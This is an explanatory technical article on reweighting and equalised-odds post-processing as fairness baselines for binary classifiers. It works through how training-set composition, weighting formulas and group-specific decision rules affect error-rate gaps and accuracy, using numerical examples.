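# Reweighting and equalised-odds post-processing as fairness baselines under different training-set compositions

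## Training-set composition and the measures of group fairness

Reweighting and equalised-odds post-processing are two methods for reducing differences in how a machine-learning classifier treats groups of people. Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Equalised-odds post-processing alters the trained classifier's decisions separately for each group so that the groups' error rates match. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) set out the classic form of reweighting, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the post-processing method. Researchers often compare newer methods with one or the other, and the result depends a good deal on the make-up of the training data.

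A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. It learns from training examples, each with a label that records the case's class. A lender's model, for example, learns from past borrowers and whether they repaid. In fairness research, each example also has a group attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. Conventions differ on which class to call positive. In hiring it is usually the outcome people want, while in predicting loan default or re-arrest it is the one they want to avoid. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, note that this difference reverses the meaning of false positives and false negatives and causes frequent confusion. In the worked examples below, positive is the desirable outcome.

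### Cells and composition

Two labels and two groups give four cells. A cell holds all the examples that share one label and one group, and the composition of a training set is the share of the data in each cell. Here is a training set of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Negative | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The same proportions occur in a widely used set of tweets. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) used it to train classifiers to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with the variety of English (African American or Standard American) as a proxy for the author's ethnicity. The training tweets are split evenly between happy and sad and between the two varieties, but 80% of the happy ones are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones are in Standard American English.

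In the table, the class ratio, which is the share of each label across both groups, is 50:50, and the groups are equally large. The base rate, which is the share of positives within one group, is 80% in group A and 20% in group B, so label and group are strongly correlated. Checking only the label and group totals would not reveal this. The odds ratio is one way to measure the correlation. The odds of being positive are 40:10, or 4, in group A and 10:40, or 1/4, in group B, so the odds ratio is 16. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no correlation. Papers on language processing call this correlation stereotyping and usually measure it within each label. In the terms of *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (2021), the table has a "symmetric 0.8" level, because one group makes up 80% of the positives and the other 80% of the negatives.

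Moving people between cells changes these quantities separately, up to a point:

| Composition | A positive | A negative | B positive | B negative | Positives overall | Group A's share | Base rates, A and B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 80%, 20% | 16 |
| Correlation removed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| No correlation, fewer positives | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 50% | 20%, 20% | 1 |
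| No correlation, larger group A | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| Original base rates, larger group A | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 68% | 80% | 80%, 20% | 16 |
| Original stereotyping, fewer positives | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 20% | 32% | 50%, 6% | 16 |

When group and class are uncorrelated, the class ratio and the group sizes can change independently, but when they are correlated, changing one also changes other quantities. The overall share of positives is the average of the two base rates, weighted by group size. Enlarging group A to 80% of the training set while keeping the base rates at 80% for group A and 20% for group B therefore raises the overall share to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If positives are instead cut to 20% of the set, while group A still makes up 80% of the positives and group B 80% of the negatives, group A shrinks to 32% of the set. Both base rates also change,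 although the odds ratio stays at 16.

In one of their settings, Han and colleagues vary the class ratio with stereotyping fixed at 90%, which also changes the group sizes. When 20% of the tweets are happy, the four combinations of class and language variety hold 18%, 2%, 8% and 72% of the data, and African American English falls to 26% of the total. An apparent effect of the class ratio may therefore be partly due to group size. Their runs without stereotyping avoid this problem because each variety of English stays at half of the data.

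Real data sets rarely isolate one kind of imbalance. The Adult data, drawn from the 1994 US census, are used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* and found that 77% of those with experiments used the Adult data. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), 32% of the people in the data are women, and 25% of all the people, 12% of the women and 31% of the men earn more than $50,000. High-earning women therefore make up under 4% of the data. In the law-school data described in the same paper, 80% of women and 80% of men passed the exam, so the classes are imbalanced but sex and outcome are uncorrelated.

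Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish class imbalance, group imbalance and spurious correlation, and find all three in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background defines the group. The largest cell holds 73% of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest holds 56 images. Their definitions compare training data with test data, so a correlation is spurious only if it disappears in the test data. By that definition, the gap in base rates between men and women in the census data is not spurious if it also appears in new data.

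### Error rates and three fairness measures

Suppose a classifier makes these predictions for the 100 people in the original table:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, really positive | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Group A, really negative | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Group B, really positive | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Group B, really negative | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the classifier predicts positive, which is 36/40 = 90% in group A and 6/10 = 60% in group B. The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus the TPR, so it is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that the classifier predicts positive, which is 4/10 = 40% in group A and 4/40 = 10% in group B. Accuracy is the same in both groups, at 42/50 = 84%, even though the classifier turns down qualified members of group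 B at four times the rate of qualified members of group A.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate. Here group A receives 40 from 50 people and group B 10 from 50, a gap of 60 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group, and the gap is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Equalised odds requires the same TPR and the same FPR; the FPR gap is also 30 points, so the classifier fails on both counts. In symbols, with Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and G for the group, demographic parity is

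P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B),

and equalised odds is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and y = 0.

Equal opportunity applies the equalised-odds condition only to cases where y = 1. Hort and colleagues counted 136 uses of the difference in positive-prediction rates, 91 of equal opportunity and 51 of equalised odds.

Some papers condense equalised odds into a single number, such as the average odds difference, which Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, define as the mean of the FPR difference and the TPR difference. In the example it is 30 points. Because the differences are signed, they can cancel out. If group B's FPR were 30 points higher than group A's, the average would be zero even though the classifier would violate both halves of the criterion. Rates calculated from few people are also unstable. Group B's TPR is based on ten people,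 so one changed prediction moves it by 10 points, compared with 2.5 in group A. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) compared six measures and found that equal opportunity became less stable when there were few positives, while demographic parity was among the most stable.

The measures also imply different ideal classifiers. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the 100 people has a TPR of 40/40 in group A and 10/10 in group B, and an FPR of 0/10 and 0/40, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly. But it gives positive predictions to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A perfect classifier's positive-prediction rates always equal the base rates, so it violates demographic parity whenever the base rates differ. Closing the gap here would take at least 30 wrong decisions, for example rejecting 15 qualified members of group A and accepting 15 unqualified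 members of group B. Kamiran and Calders prove the general rule that, starting from a perfect classifier, the smallest possible loss of accuracy is the smaller group's share of the data times the reduction in the gap, which here is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Hardt and colleagues consider this a strong objection to demographic parity. They add that demographic parity lets a firm choose qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, provided the percentages match. Their argument assumes that the labels are right. Kamiran and Calders, who measure discrimination by the gap in positive rates, start from cases where the labels may be wrong, such as an employment bureau whose records reflect years of favouring white men for senior posts. A classifier that perfectly reproduces those records satisfies equalised odds but continues the old preference. The choice between the criteria depends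 largely on how far one trusts the labels. Another objection to equalised odds is that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier that can be built will generally have unequal error rates, and forcing them to match makes it worse for some groups than it could be. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates show who is harmed by mistakes, and that reporting them gives decision makers a reason to collect better data.

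Training-set composition helps to produce those unequal rates. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses a classifier that applies one rule to both groups without seeing the group attribute. When few positives come from group B, training fits the decision boundary mainly to the other cells, and the boundary can cut through group B's positives and lower their TPR. Differences in base rates and in group size each have this effect separately. Under the paper's conditions, the TPR gap has one lower bound that rises with the difference in base rates, and another that rises at least in proportion to how far the larger group exceeds half the data. Uneven cells do not guarantee uneven error rates, because both results require group B to be over-represented among the positives that fall just short of the boundary. The group-size result also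 requires that, in that region, a member of group B is more likely to be positive than a member of group A with the same features.

### Before, during and after training

A developer can change the training data (pre-processing), the learning procedure (in-processing) or the finished classifier's outputs (post-processing). Hort and colleagues found 123 publications that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some using more than one.

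Reweighting is a pre-processing method that computes a weight for each cell from the cell counts and passes the weighted examples to an ordinary learning algorithm. Equalised-odds post-processing changes some of an existing classifier's predictions by a rule that depends on the group. *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) notes that reweighting was introduced to enforce demographic parity, so the two methods began with different aims. The equal-opportunity training penalty, one of the methods Han and colleagues tested, has a similar name to equalised-odds post-processing but acts during training, by adding a term to the loss that pushes the groups' losses together.

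Both methods take little computation, so they are natural baselines that a more elaborate method ought to beat. Reweighting needs four counts and one training run. Post-processing a yes-or-no classifier for two groups requires solving a linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints) in four variables, with no retraining. Both work with almost any model, though reweighting needs a learner that accepts weights; Kamiran and Calders offer resampling for those that do not. The survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains that pre-processing methods, such as reweighting, help someone who has the training data but perhaps not the model, while post-processing works on the outputs.

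Standard software has made reweighting and equalised-odds post-processing even easier to use. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a rival toolkit, lists both among the methods in AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source fairness library. Fairlearn, another open-source library, offers equalised odds as a setting in a tool that wraps any model compatible with scikit-learn, the common Python machine-learning package. Hort and colleagues identified the five methods that researchers most often use for comparison, one of which changes the training data by sampling and relabelling and another of which modifies a trained classifier.

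The two methods require group membership at different stages. Reweighting needs it only in training. Kamiran and Calders intended this because they thought it contradictory to consult a person's group in order to make decisions independent of it, and they worried about "reverse discrimination" where a decision maker is legally accountable. Post-processing needs both group and label for a sample of data to work out its rule, and then needs the group of every new person at prediction time. Fairlearn's user guide cautions that separate rules for separate groups might count as disparate treatment under US anti-discrimination law, or as direct discrimination under EU law. A lender that is not allowed to ask applicants their ethnicity, or does not record it, cannot apply ethnicity-specific rules to them.

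## How reweighting changes the training data

Kamiran and Calders choose their weights so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. Later researchers have often used the name "reweighting" for a different formula, and the two formulas can change the same example's weight in opposite directions.

### Kamiran–Calders weights

The algorithm works out the share of the data that each cell would hold if group and label were independent, which is the group's share times the label's share. It then divides this expected share by the share the cell really holds:

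w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

Reweighting gives the same weight to all training examples that share a group and label. The weight is above 1 if there are fewer of these examples than there would be if group and label were independent, and below 1 if there are more.

Kamiran and Calders give an example with ten job applicants, in which the employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. Women are 50% of the applicants and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if acceptance were independent of sex, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up only 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

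| Cell | Applicants | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Before weighting, 80% of the men and 40% of the women are positive. Afterwards the rate is 3/5 = 60% for both. Weighting equalises the groups' rates whatever the starting composition. The weighted count of a cell is n_g × n_y / n, where n is the number of examples, n_g the size of the group and n_y the number of examples with the label. A group's two cells add up to n_g, so each group keeps its size, and a label's two cells add up to n_y, so the class ratio stays the same too. Every group's weighted positive rate therefore equals the overall positive rate, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to preserve because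 a bank or a university often has a fixed number of loans or places to give.

They also proposed a more intrusive method, "massaging", which reaches the same balance by changing labels instead of weights. In the example of ten applicants, it would relabel one rejected woman as accepted and one accepted man as rejected, choosing the people whom a preliminary classifier places nearest the borderline.

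### From weights to a trained classifier

Most learning algorithms look for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. With weights, the quantity to minimise becomes

L = (1/n) Σ w(gᵢ, yᵢ) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i and ℓ is the loss on that example. An example with weight 2 affects this sum exactly as two copies of it would. In the hiring data, a mistake on the rejected man costs three times as much as the same mistake on a rejected woman. Kamiran and Calders accordingly describe their method as a kind of cost-sensitive learning, in which some errors are more expensive than others. Algorithms that work from frequencies, such as decision trees and naive Bayes, add up weights where they would otherwise count examples. Multiplying all the weights by one constant does not move the minimum, although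 it does change how strongly a fixed penalty on model complexity acts.

The reweighing tool in AI Fairness 360's Python package, AIF360, only attaches the weights to the data set. The developer still has to train a model that uses them.

Resampling approximates reweighting for learners that cannot use weights. In Kamiran and Calders's uniform sampling, the algorithm draws examples at random, with replacement, until each cell reaches its expected size. For the ten applicants, it would draw three from the two accepted women and duplicate the one rejected man. Their preferential sampling instead duplicates or removes the examples closest to the decision boundary, on the theory that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, describes another form of resampling that uses the weights as relative chances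 of selection, so an example with weight 2.4 is four times as likely to be drawn each time as one with weight 0.6.

Resampling matches the weighted data only on average, and random draws leave some examples out. Down-sampling wastes more data because it cuts every cell to the size of the smallest. If the smallest of four cells holds 2% of the data, down-sampling discards 92% of the examples.

### The census-income experiment

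Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on census-income data for 48,842 people, in which the base rates of men and women differ by 19.45 percentage points. They used ten-fold cross-validation, rebalanced only the training folds, and measured fairness by the demographic-parity gap.

An ordinary decision tree had a gap of 16.48 points and an accuracy of 86.05%. Withholding the sex attribute barely changed the gap (16.65 points), because other attributes, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife, reveal sex. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.32 points and accuracy to 84.3%. For a classifier that copies the labels of the seven most similar people, it reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11.

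These figures are for preferential sampling and should not be quoted for reweighting, for which Kamiran and Calders published results only as charts. They report that reweighting kept accuracy high, but that both reweighting and uniform sampling had a worse trade-off between accuracy and discrimination than massaging. They did not compare TPR or FPR across groups, so the experiment does not test equalised odds.

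In a further test with massaged data, Kamiran and Calders varied a nearest-neighbour classifier's number of neighbours from 1 to 19. Using more neighbours makes the classifier less sensitive to individual examples, and both its accuracy and its discrimination increased. They concluded that cleaning the data works best with unstable learners, which react strongly to changes in the training set.

### Inverse-frequency weights

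Much later work gives all cells the same total weight. With two groups and two labels, the formula is

w(g, y) = n / (4 × n_gy),

where n_gy is the number of examples in the cell and the factor of 4 makes the weights average 1. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, call this joint balance. The weighted loss becomes the plain average of the four cells' own average losses, so a cell of 50 people counts as much as a cell of 5,000.

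Kamiran–Calders weights remove the correlation between group and label and leave everything else alone. Inverse-frequency weights also even out the class ratio and the group sizes. The two schemes coincide when each label and each group already makes up half of the data, as in the table of 100 people at the start, where both give 0.625 to the cells of 40 and 2.5 to the cells of 10. With a less even composition they can disagree sharply:

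| Cell | Observed share | Share if independent | Kamiran–Calders weight | Inverse-frequency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, A | 18% | 23.4% | 1.3 | 1.39 |
| Positive, B | 72% | 66.6% | 0.925 | 0.35 |
| Negative, A | 8% | 2.6% | 0.325 | 3.13 |
| Negative, B | 2% | 7.4% | 3.7 | 12.5 |

Negatives in group A make up 8% of the data. Inverse-frequency weighting triples their influence because 8% is well below an even quarter. The Kamiran–Calders formula cuts their influence by two thirds because group A is small and negatives are rare, so independence would predict only 2.6%. The two weights differ by a factor of almost ten. Two papers that both list "reweighting" as a baseline may therefore have used quite different methods, so readers need to check the formula. The weight of 12.5 also makes the fit depend heavily on a few examples, which matters when cells are small.

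The schemes suit different fairness measures. Kamiran–Calders weights equalise the groups' positive rates in the data, which is demographic parity applied to the labels. Liang, Hsieh and Lee build on these weights for that purpose in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*. Inverse-frequency weights are closer to equalised odds. Han, Baldwin and Cohn point out that the usual cross-entropy loss on one group's positives is the average negative log of the predicted probability of being positive, so reducing it tends to raise that group's TPR. Likewise, reducing the loss on a group's negatives tends to lower its FPR. When all four cells have equal weight, neither group's errors dominate the loss. The connection is loose, though, because error rates depend only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls, and minimising the average of the four losses does not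 make them equal.

Evening out the classes can be expensive. Han, Baldwin and Cohn trained classifiers to identify which of 28 professions a person has from an online biography, with gender as the group, and summarised the differences in TPR between men and women across professions:

| Weighting | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Equal total weight for each gender | 82.3% | 15.6 |
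| Inverse-frequency | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Equal weight for each gender within each profession | 79.4% | 9.7 |

Balancing the genders overall did almost nothing, since it left the correlation between gender and profession in place. Inverse-frequency weights halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. The scheme in the last row, which Han, Baldwin and Cohn designed for equal opportunity, balances the genders within each profession but keeps common professions common. It achieved most of that reduction while lowering accuracy by 2.9 points. Much of the accuracy loss from inverse-frequency weighting here thus seems to come from treating rare professions as if they were as frequent as common ones.

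### FairBalance and equalised odds

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, asked which weights could lead a classifier to equalised odds if the developer changes nothing else about training. Their answer starts from a property of logistic regression, a standard model that outputs a probability. At the minimum of the weighted loss, the errors in one direction balance the errors in the other. Let T be the average predicted probability among a group's positives and F the average among its negatives. These are smoothed versions of the TPR and FPR, based on probabilities and not on yes-or-no decisions. If the errors balance within the group, then

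W₁ × (1 − T) = W₀ × F, so W₁ / W₀ = F / (1 − T),

where W₁ and W₀ are the total weights of the group's positives and negatives.

Equalised odds, in this smoothed sense, means that T and F are the same in every group. The right-hand side is then the same in every group, so the left-hand side must be too. Equalised odds therefore requires every group to have the same weighted class distribution. Both Kamiran–Calders and inverse-frequency weights meet this condition, but unweighted training does not meet it whenever base rates differ between groups.

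The condition is not sufficient. Suppose 90% of the weighted data in each group is positive, so W₁/W₀ = 9. If one group has T = 95% and F = 45%, and the other has T = 98% and F = 18%, both pairs satisfy the equation, but the FPRs differ by 27 percentage points.

A 1:1 ratio within each group gives a stronger guarantee. T + F then equals 1 in every group, so the average odds difference on the training data is zero. This still does not guarantee equalised odds. If one group has T = 80% and F = 20% and another has T = 60% and F = 40%, both sum to 1, but the classifier performs better for the first group, with a higher T and a lower F.

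The proof also requires errors to balance within each group, which Yu and colleagues derive by assuming that the groups' data distributions are independent. Logistic regression without a complexity penalty meets this requirement if group membership is an input, because fitting the group's coefficient balances that group's errors. If group membership is not an input, the errors need to balance only over the whole data set, and the guarantee no longer holds. A developer who chose reweighting to avoid using group membership in decisions therefore cannot rely on the guarantee.

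FairBalance weights are n_g / n_gy, which makes each group half positive and half negative but keeps the groups' relative sizes. Scaled to average 1, they would be 0.72, 0.51, 1.63 and 18.5 for the four cells of the 18/72/8/2 example, in the order of the table. Yu and colleagues also tested inverse-frequency weights, which are proportional to 1/n_gy. They trained logistic regression on 30 random splits of each of eight data sets. Four of the data sets had two sensitive attributes and hence four groups. Each entry in this table gives median test results for no weighting / Kamiran–Calders / inverse-frequency / FairBalance. The gaps are the largest between any two groups, in percentage points, and are calculated from actual yes-or-no decisions.

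| Data set | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 85 / 84 / 81 / 81 | 19 / 17 / 8 / 8 | 14 / 8 / 5 / 3 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67 / 67 / 66 / 66 | 23 / 11 / 10 / 7 | 31 / 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Heart disease | 83 / 84 / 83 / 83 | 11 / 9 / 9 / 9 | 8 / 8 / 6 / 7 |
| Bank marketing | 90 / 90 / 83 / 84 | 13 / 9 / 6 / 7 | 9 / 4 / 2 / 2 |
| German credit | 76 / 75 / 70 / 72 | 25 / 12 / 17 / 21 | 29 / 16 / 18 / 15 |
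| Credit-card default | 81 / 81 / 68 / 69 | 4 / 1 / 16 / 17 | 6 / 5 / 11 / 13 |
| Student grades, Portuguese | 92 / 91 / 89 / 89 | 4 / 2 / 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 / 6 / 6 |
| Student grades, mathematics | 91 / 91 / 91 / 91 | 5 / 3 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 3 / 4 / 4 |

Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance, mainly because it was in the top rank for the smoothed average odds gap on all eight data sets, while Kamiran–Calders weights were in the top rank on six. But for the smoothed TPR gap, Kamiran–Calders weights were in the top rank on six data sets and FairBalance on four. Kamiran–Calders weights also never lowered accuracy by more than one point.

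The credit-default data show most clearly how the smoothed average odds gap can mislead a developer who checks nothing else. FairBalance cut that gap from 8 points to 1, but the gap in actual decisions more than doubled and accuracy fell by 12 points. The model's ability to rank customers by risk hardly changed, but training on half-and-half data shifted its predicted probabilities and moved many more customers across the 50% threshold.

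On the training data, the smoothed average odds gap was 0.00 on five of the data sets and one or two points on the other three, all of which had two sensitive attributes. The smoothed TPR gap was as high as 9 points. FairBalance took under a second on the credit-default data. Fair-SMOTE, which balances the cells by generating synthetic examples, took about ten minutes and reached similar accuracy and gaps.

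### Balanced data, unfair predictions

None of these schemes guarantees that a classifier trained on balanced data will make balanced predictions. Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage of pre-processing in general. A classifier predicts from the features, and weights that depend only on group and label cannot change how the features are distributed within a cell.

In the example of ten applicants, reweighting removes the gap between men and women from the training data but not from a classifier's predictions. The four people who applied for board-level jobs, three men and a woman, all succeeded. The three who applied for jobs in education, all women, failed. In healthcare, the employer accepted one man and one woman and rejected one man. Suppose a classifier uses only the type of job. With Kamiran–Calders weights, healthcare has 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25 on the positive side and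 2 on the negative side, so the classifier accepts healthcare and board applicants and rejects education applicants. It accepts all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 points, compared with 40 points in the original labels. With inverse-frequency weights, healthcare has 1.875 on the positive side and 2.5 on the negative side, so the classifier rejects healthcare applicants too. It then accepts 60% of the men and 20% of the women.

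Job type is a proxy for sex here. Liang and colleagues try to deal with proxies by letting the weights depend on other attributes too. Their method solves a linear program that reduces the gap between groups among people with the same attributes, while keeping each cell's total weight the same as in Kamiran and Calders' method. A tuning parameter controls how far individual weights may move from the original ones, and at one extreme the method is identical to ordinary reweighting.

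Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested when balancing works, using the Kamiran–Calders ratio to define balanced data. They trained image classifiers to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and added a strip of red or blue noise to each picture to represent the group. Colour and label were strongly correlated in the original training data but not in the test data. Without balancing, the classifier relied on the colour, and its equalised-odds gap was 0.539. Balancing reduced the gap to 0.018 and raised accuracy in the worst-off cell from 38% to 84%. The strip's colour could no longer be recovered from the model's internal representation.

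In that experiment, colour depended only on group. Schrouff and colleagues then made it depend on both group and label, so that colour matched the label exactly in one group and never varied in the other. Colour still helped predict the label after balancing. The equalised-odds gap was 0.554, about as large as in the simpler case without balancing, and the classifier got essentially every example in the worst-off cell wrong. In another version, they added a green cross whose position was also correlated with label and group. Balancing on colour did not correct for the cross, and a gap of 0.094 remained. Group and label were uncorrelated in the balanced training sets in all of these cases, so checking the weighted cell counts would not have distinguished the good outcome from the bad ones.

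One response is to adjust the weights based on the classifier's predictions instead of keeping them fixed. The method in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) measures how far a classifier violates the chosen criterion and changes the weights accordingly. For equal opportunity, if a group's TPR is below the overall TPR, the method gives more weight to that group's positives, which tends to make the classifier get more of them right. Measuring the TPR requires correct labels, but in practice the method has to use the recorded ones, which may be wrong.

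## How equalised-odds post-processing changes the decisions

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets a trained classifier's error rates directly by overriding some of its decisions at random, whereas reweighting affects those rates only through the training data.

### The linear program

For a classifier that gives yes-or-no predictions for two groups, the developer estimates each group's FPR and TPR from a sample of people with known labels and groups, and plots them as a point, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. A perfect classifier is at (0, 1), the top left corner. Classifiers that decide by chance lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For example, accepting 30% of people at random gives an FPR and a TPR of 30%.

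The adjusted decision may depend only on the original prediction, the group and chance. Two probabilities therefore describe any possible rule within a group: k, the chance that a positive prediction stays positive, and f, the chance that a negative prediction becomes positive. The new rates are

FPR′ = k × FPR + f × (1 − FPR)

TPR′ = k × TPR + f × (1 − TPR).

With k = 1 and f = 0, the predictions don't change. Setting both to 0 rejects everyone, which gives the point (0, 0), and setting both to 1 accepts everyone, which gives (1, 1). With k = 0 and f = 1, every prediction is reversed. These four settings give the corners of a parallelogram, and intermediate probabilities can place the group at any point inside it.

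Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the possible solutions are the points where the two parallelograms overlap. Both contain the diagonal, so a solution always exists, though it may be no better than guessing. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) confirms that a solution also always exists when the developer starts from scores instead of yes-or-no predictions.

It remains to choose the cheapest common point. If a false positive costs c₁, a false negative costs c₂, and π is the share of positives across both groups, the average cost is

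c₁ × (1 − π) × FPR′ + c₂ × π × (1 − TPR′).

The cost and the two equality conditions are linear in the four probabilities (k and f for each group), so choosing the probabilities is a linear program. There is always a best solution at a corner of the permitted region, and with two groups a developer can find it by comparing the cost at a few corners. Because the groups have the same rates, their sizes and base rates affect the cost only through π. The method also works with more than two groups, but each extra group can only shrink the overlap.

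### A worked example

Suppose group A has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80, and group B has an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.70. The classifier is better for group A on both counts, and B's parallelogram lies entirely inside A's. The best common point, unless positives are very rare or very common, is therefore B's own point, (0.20, 0.70). Group B's decisions stay as they are, and group A has to move. Its two probabilities must satisfy

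0.1k + 0.9f = 0.2 and 0.8k + 0.2f = 0.7,

which gives k = 0.843 and f = 0.129. The rule keeps about 84.3% of group A's positive predictions and turns about 12.9% of its negative predictions positive.

If group A has 500 members, of whom 40% are really positive, the effect is:

| Group A | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives accepted, out of 200 | 160 | 140 |
| Real negatives accepted, out of 300 | 30 | 60 |
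| Accuracy | 86% | 76% |

The rule changes about 70 decisions, about 60 from right to wrong and about 10 from wrong to right. Because it does not distinguish clear cases from borderline ones, an outstanding applicant is as likely to lose a positive decision as a marginal applicant.

Equalising the odds sometimes requires changing predictions in both groups. The classifier for 100 people in the first section had an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90% in group A, and an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 60% in group B. Neither group's parallelogram contains the other's, and the best common point is where their upper edges cross, at an FPR of 4/13 (31%) and a TPR of 9/13 (69%). Post-processing reaches this point by turning 3/13 of group A's positive predictions negative and 3/13 of group B's negative predictions positive. Accuracy falls from 84% to 69% in both groups.

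### Collapse to a constant classifier

In the first example, if both kinds of error have the same cost, the average cost is the error rate. At group B's point it is 0.3π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.1π. Predicting negative for everyone also satisfies equalised odds and has an error rate of π, so it is more accurate when π < 0.2 + 0.1π, that is, when fewer than 2/9 (22.2%) of all cases are positive. Predicting positive for everyone is the most accurate solution when more than 8/11 (72.7%) are positive.

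| Positives overall | Error at B's point | Error, all negative | Error, all positive | Most accurate solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5% | 5% | 95% | All negative |
| 20% | 22% | 20% | 80% | All negative |
| 25% | 22.5% | 25% | 75% | B's point |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | B's point |
| 80% | 28% | 80% | 20% | All positive |

A change in the class ratio can therefore make the method collapse even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Predicting negative for everyone beats a common point when the odds of being positive, π/(1 − π), are below FPR/TPR at that point. For group A's original point, this happens when fewer than 1/9 of cases are positive. If 20% of each group is positive, group A's classifier is right 88% of the time and well worth using. But equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, and the best joint solution is to predict negative for everyone.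 The TPR and FPR gaps are then zero, so a developer who checks only the gaps will see a perfect result.

Whether the decisions collapse to a single prediction also depends on how the errors are weighted. If a false negative counts five times as much as a false positive, predicting negative for everyone is optimal only when fewer than 2/37 of cases (5.4%) are positive. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) explicitly allows for cases in which a constant classifier is optimal.

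A better algorithm cannot always prevent this. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that, for some populations, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than a constant one. In one of their examples, 65% of cases are positive. The most accurate unconstrained classifier is right 68.75% of the time, but its TPR is 36% in one group and 100% in the other. No classifier with equal TPRs beats the 65% accuracy of accepting everyone. The result also applies to equalised odds, because it is a stricter condition than equal opportunity.

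### Scores and group thresholds

Many classifiers produce a score, such as an estimated probability of repaying a loan, and accept people who score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both FPR and TPR. Plotting the two rates at every threshold traces a group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Randomisation therefore lets a group reach the whole area between the diagonal and its curve, including any dents in the curve.

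The rest of the construction is the same. It finds where the groups' areas overlap and picks the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss. At each FPR, the upper edge of the overlap is the lowest of the groups' curves. Within each group, mixing two thresholds is enough to reach any chosen point. People scoring above the upper threshold get a positive decision, people scoring below the lower one get a negative decision, and a weighted coin toss decides for those in between.

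Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. If one group's ROC curve lies above the other's, randomisation is necessary because no single threshold on the higher curve gives a point on the lower one. Where the curves cross, one fixed threshold per group suffices, but the crossing may be a poor compromise between false positives and false negatives. If the curves coincide, fixed thresholds work at every point, even if they differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues give an example in which group membership shifts everyone's score by a constant.

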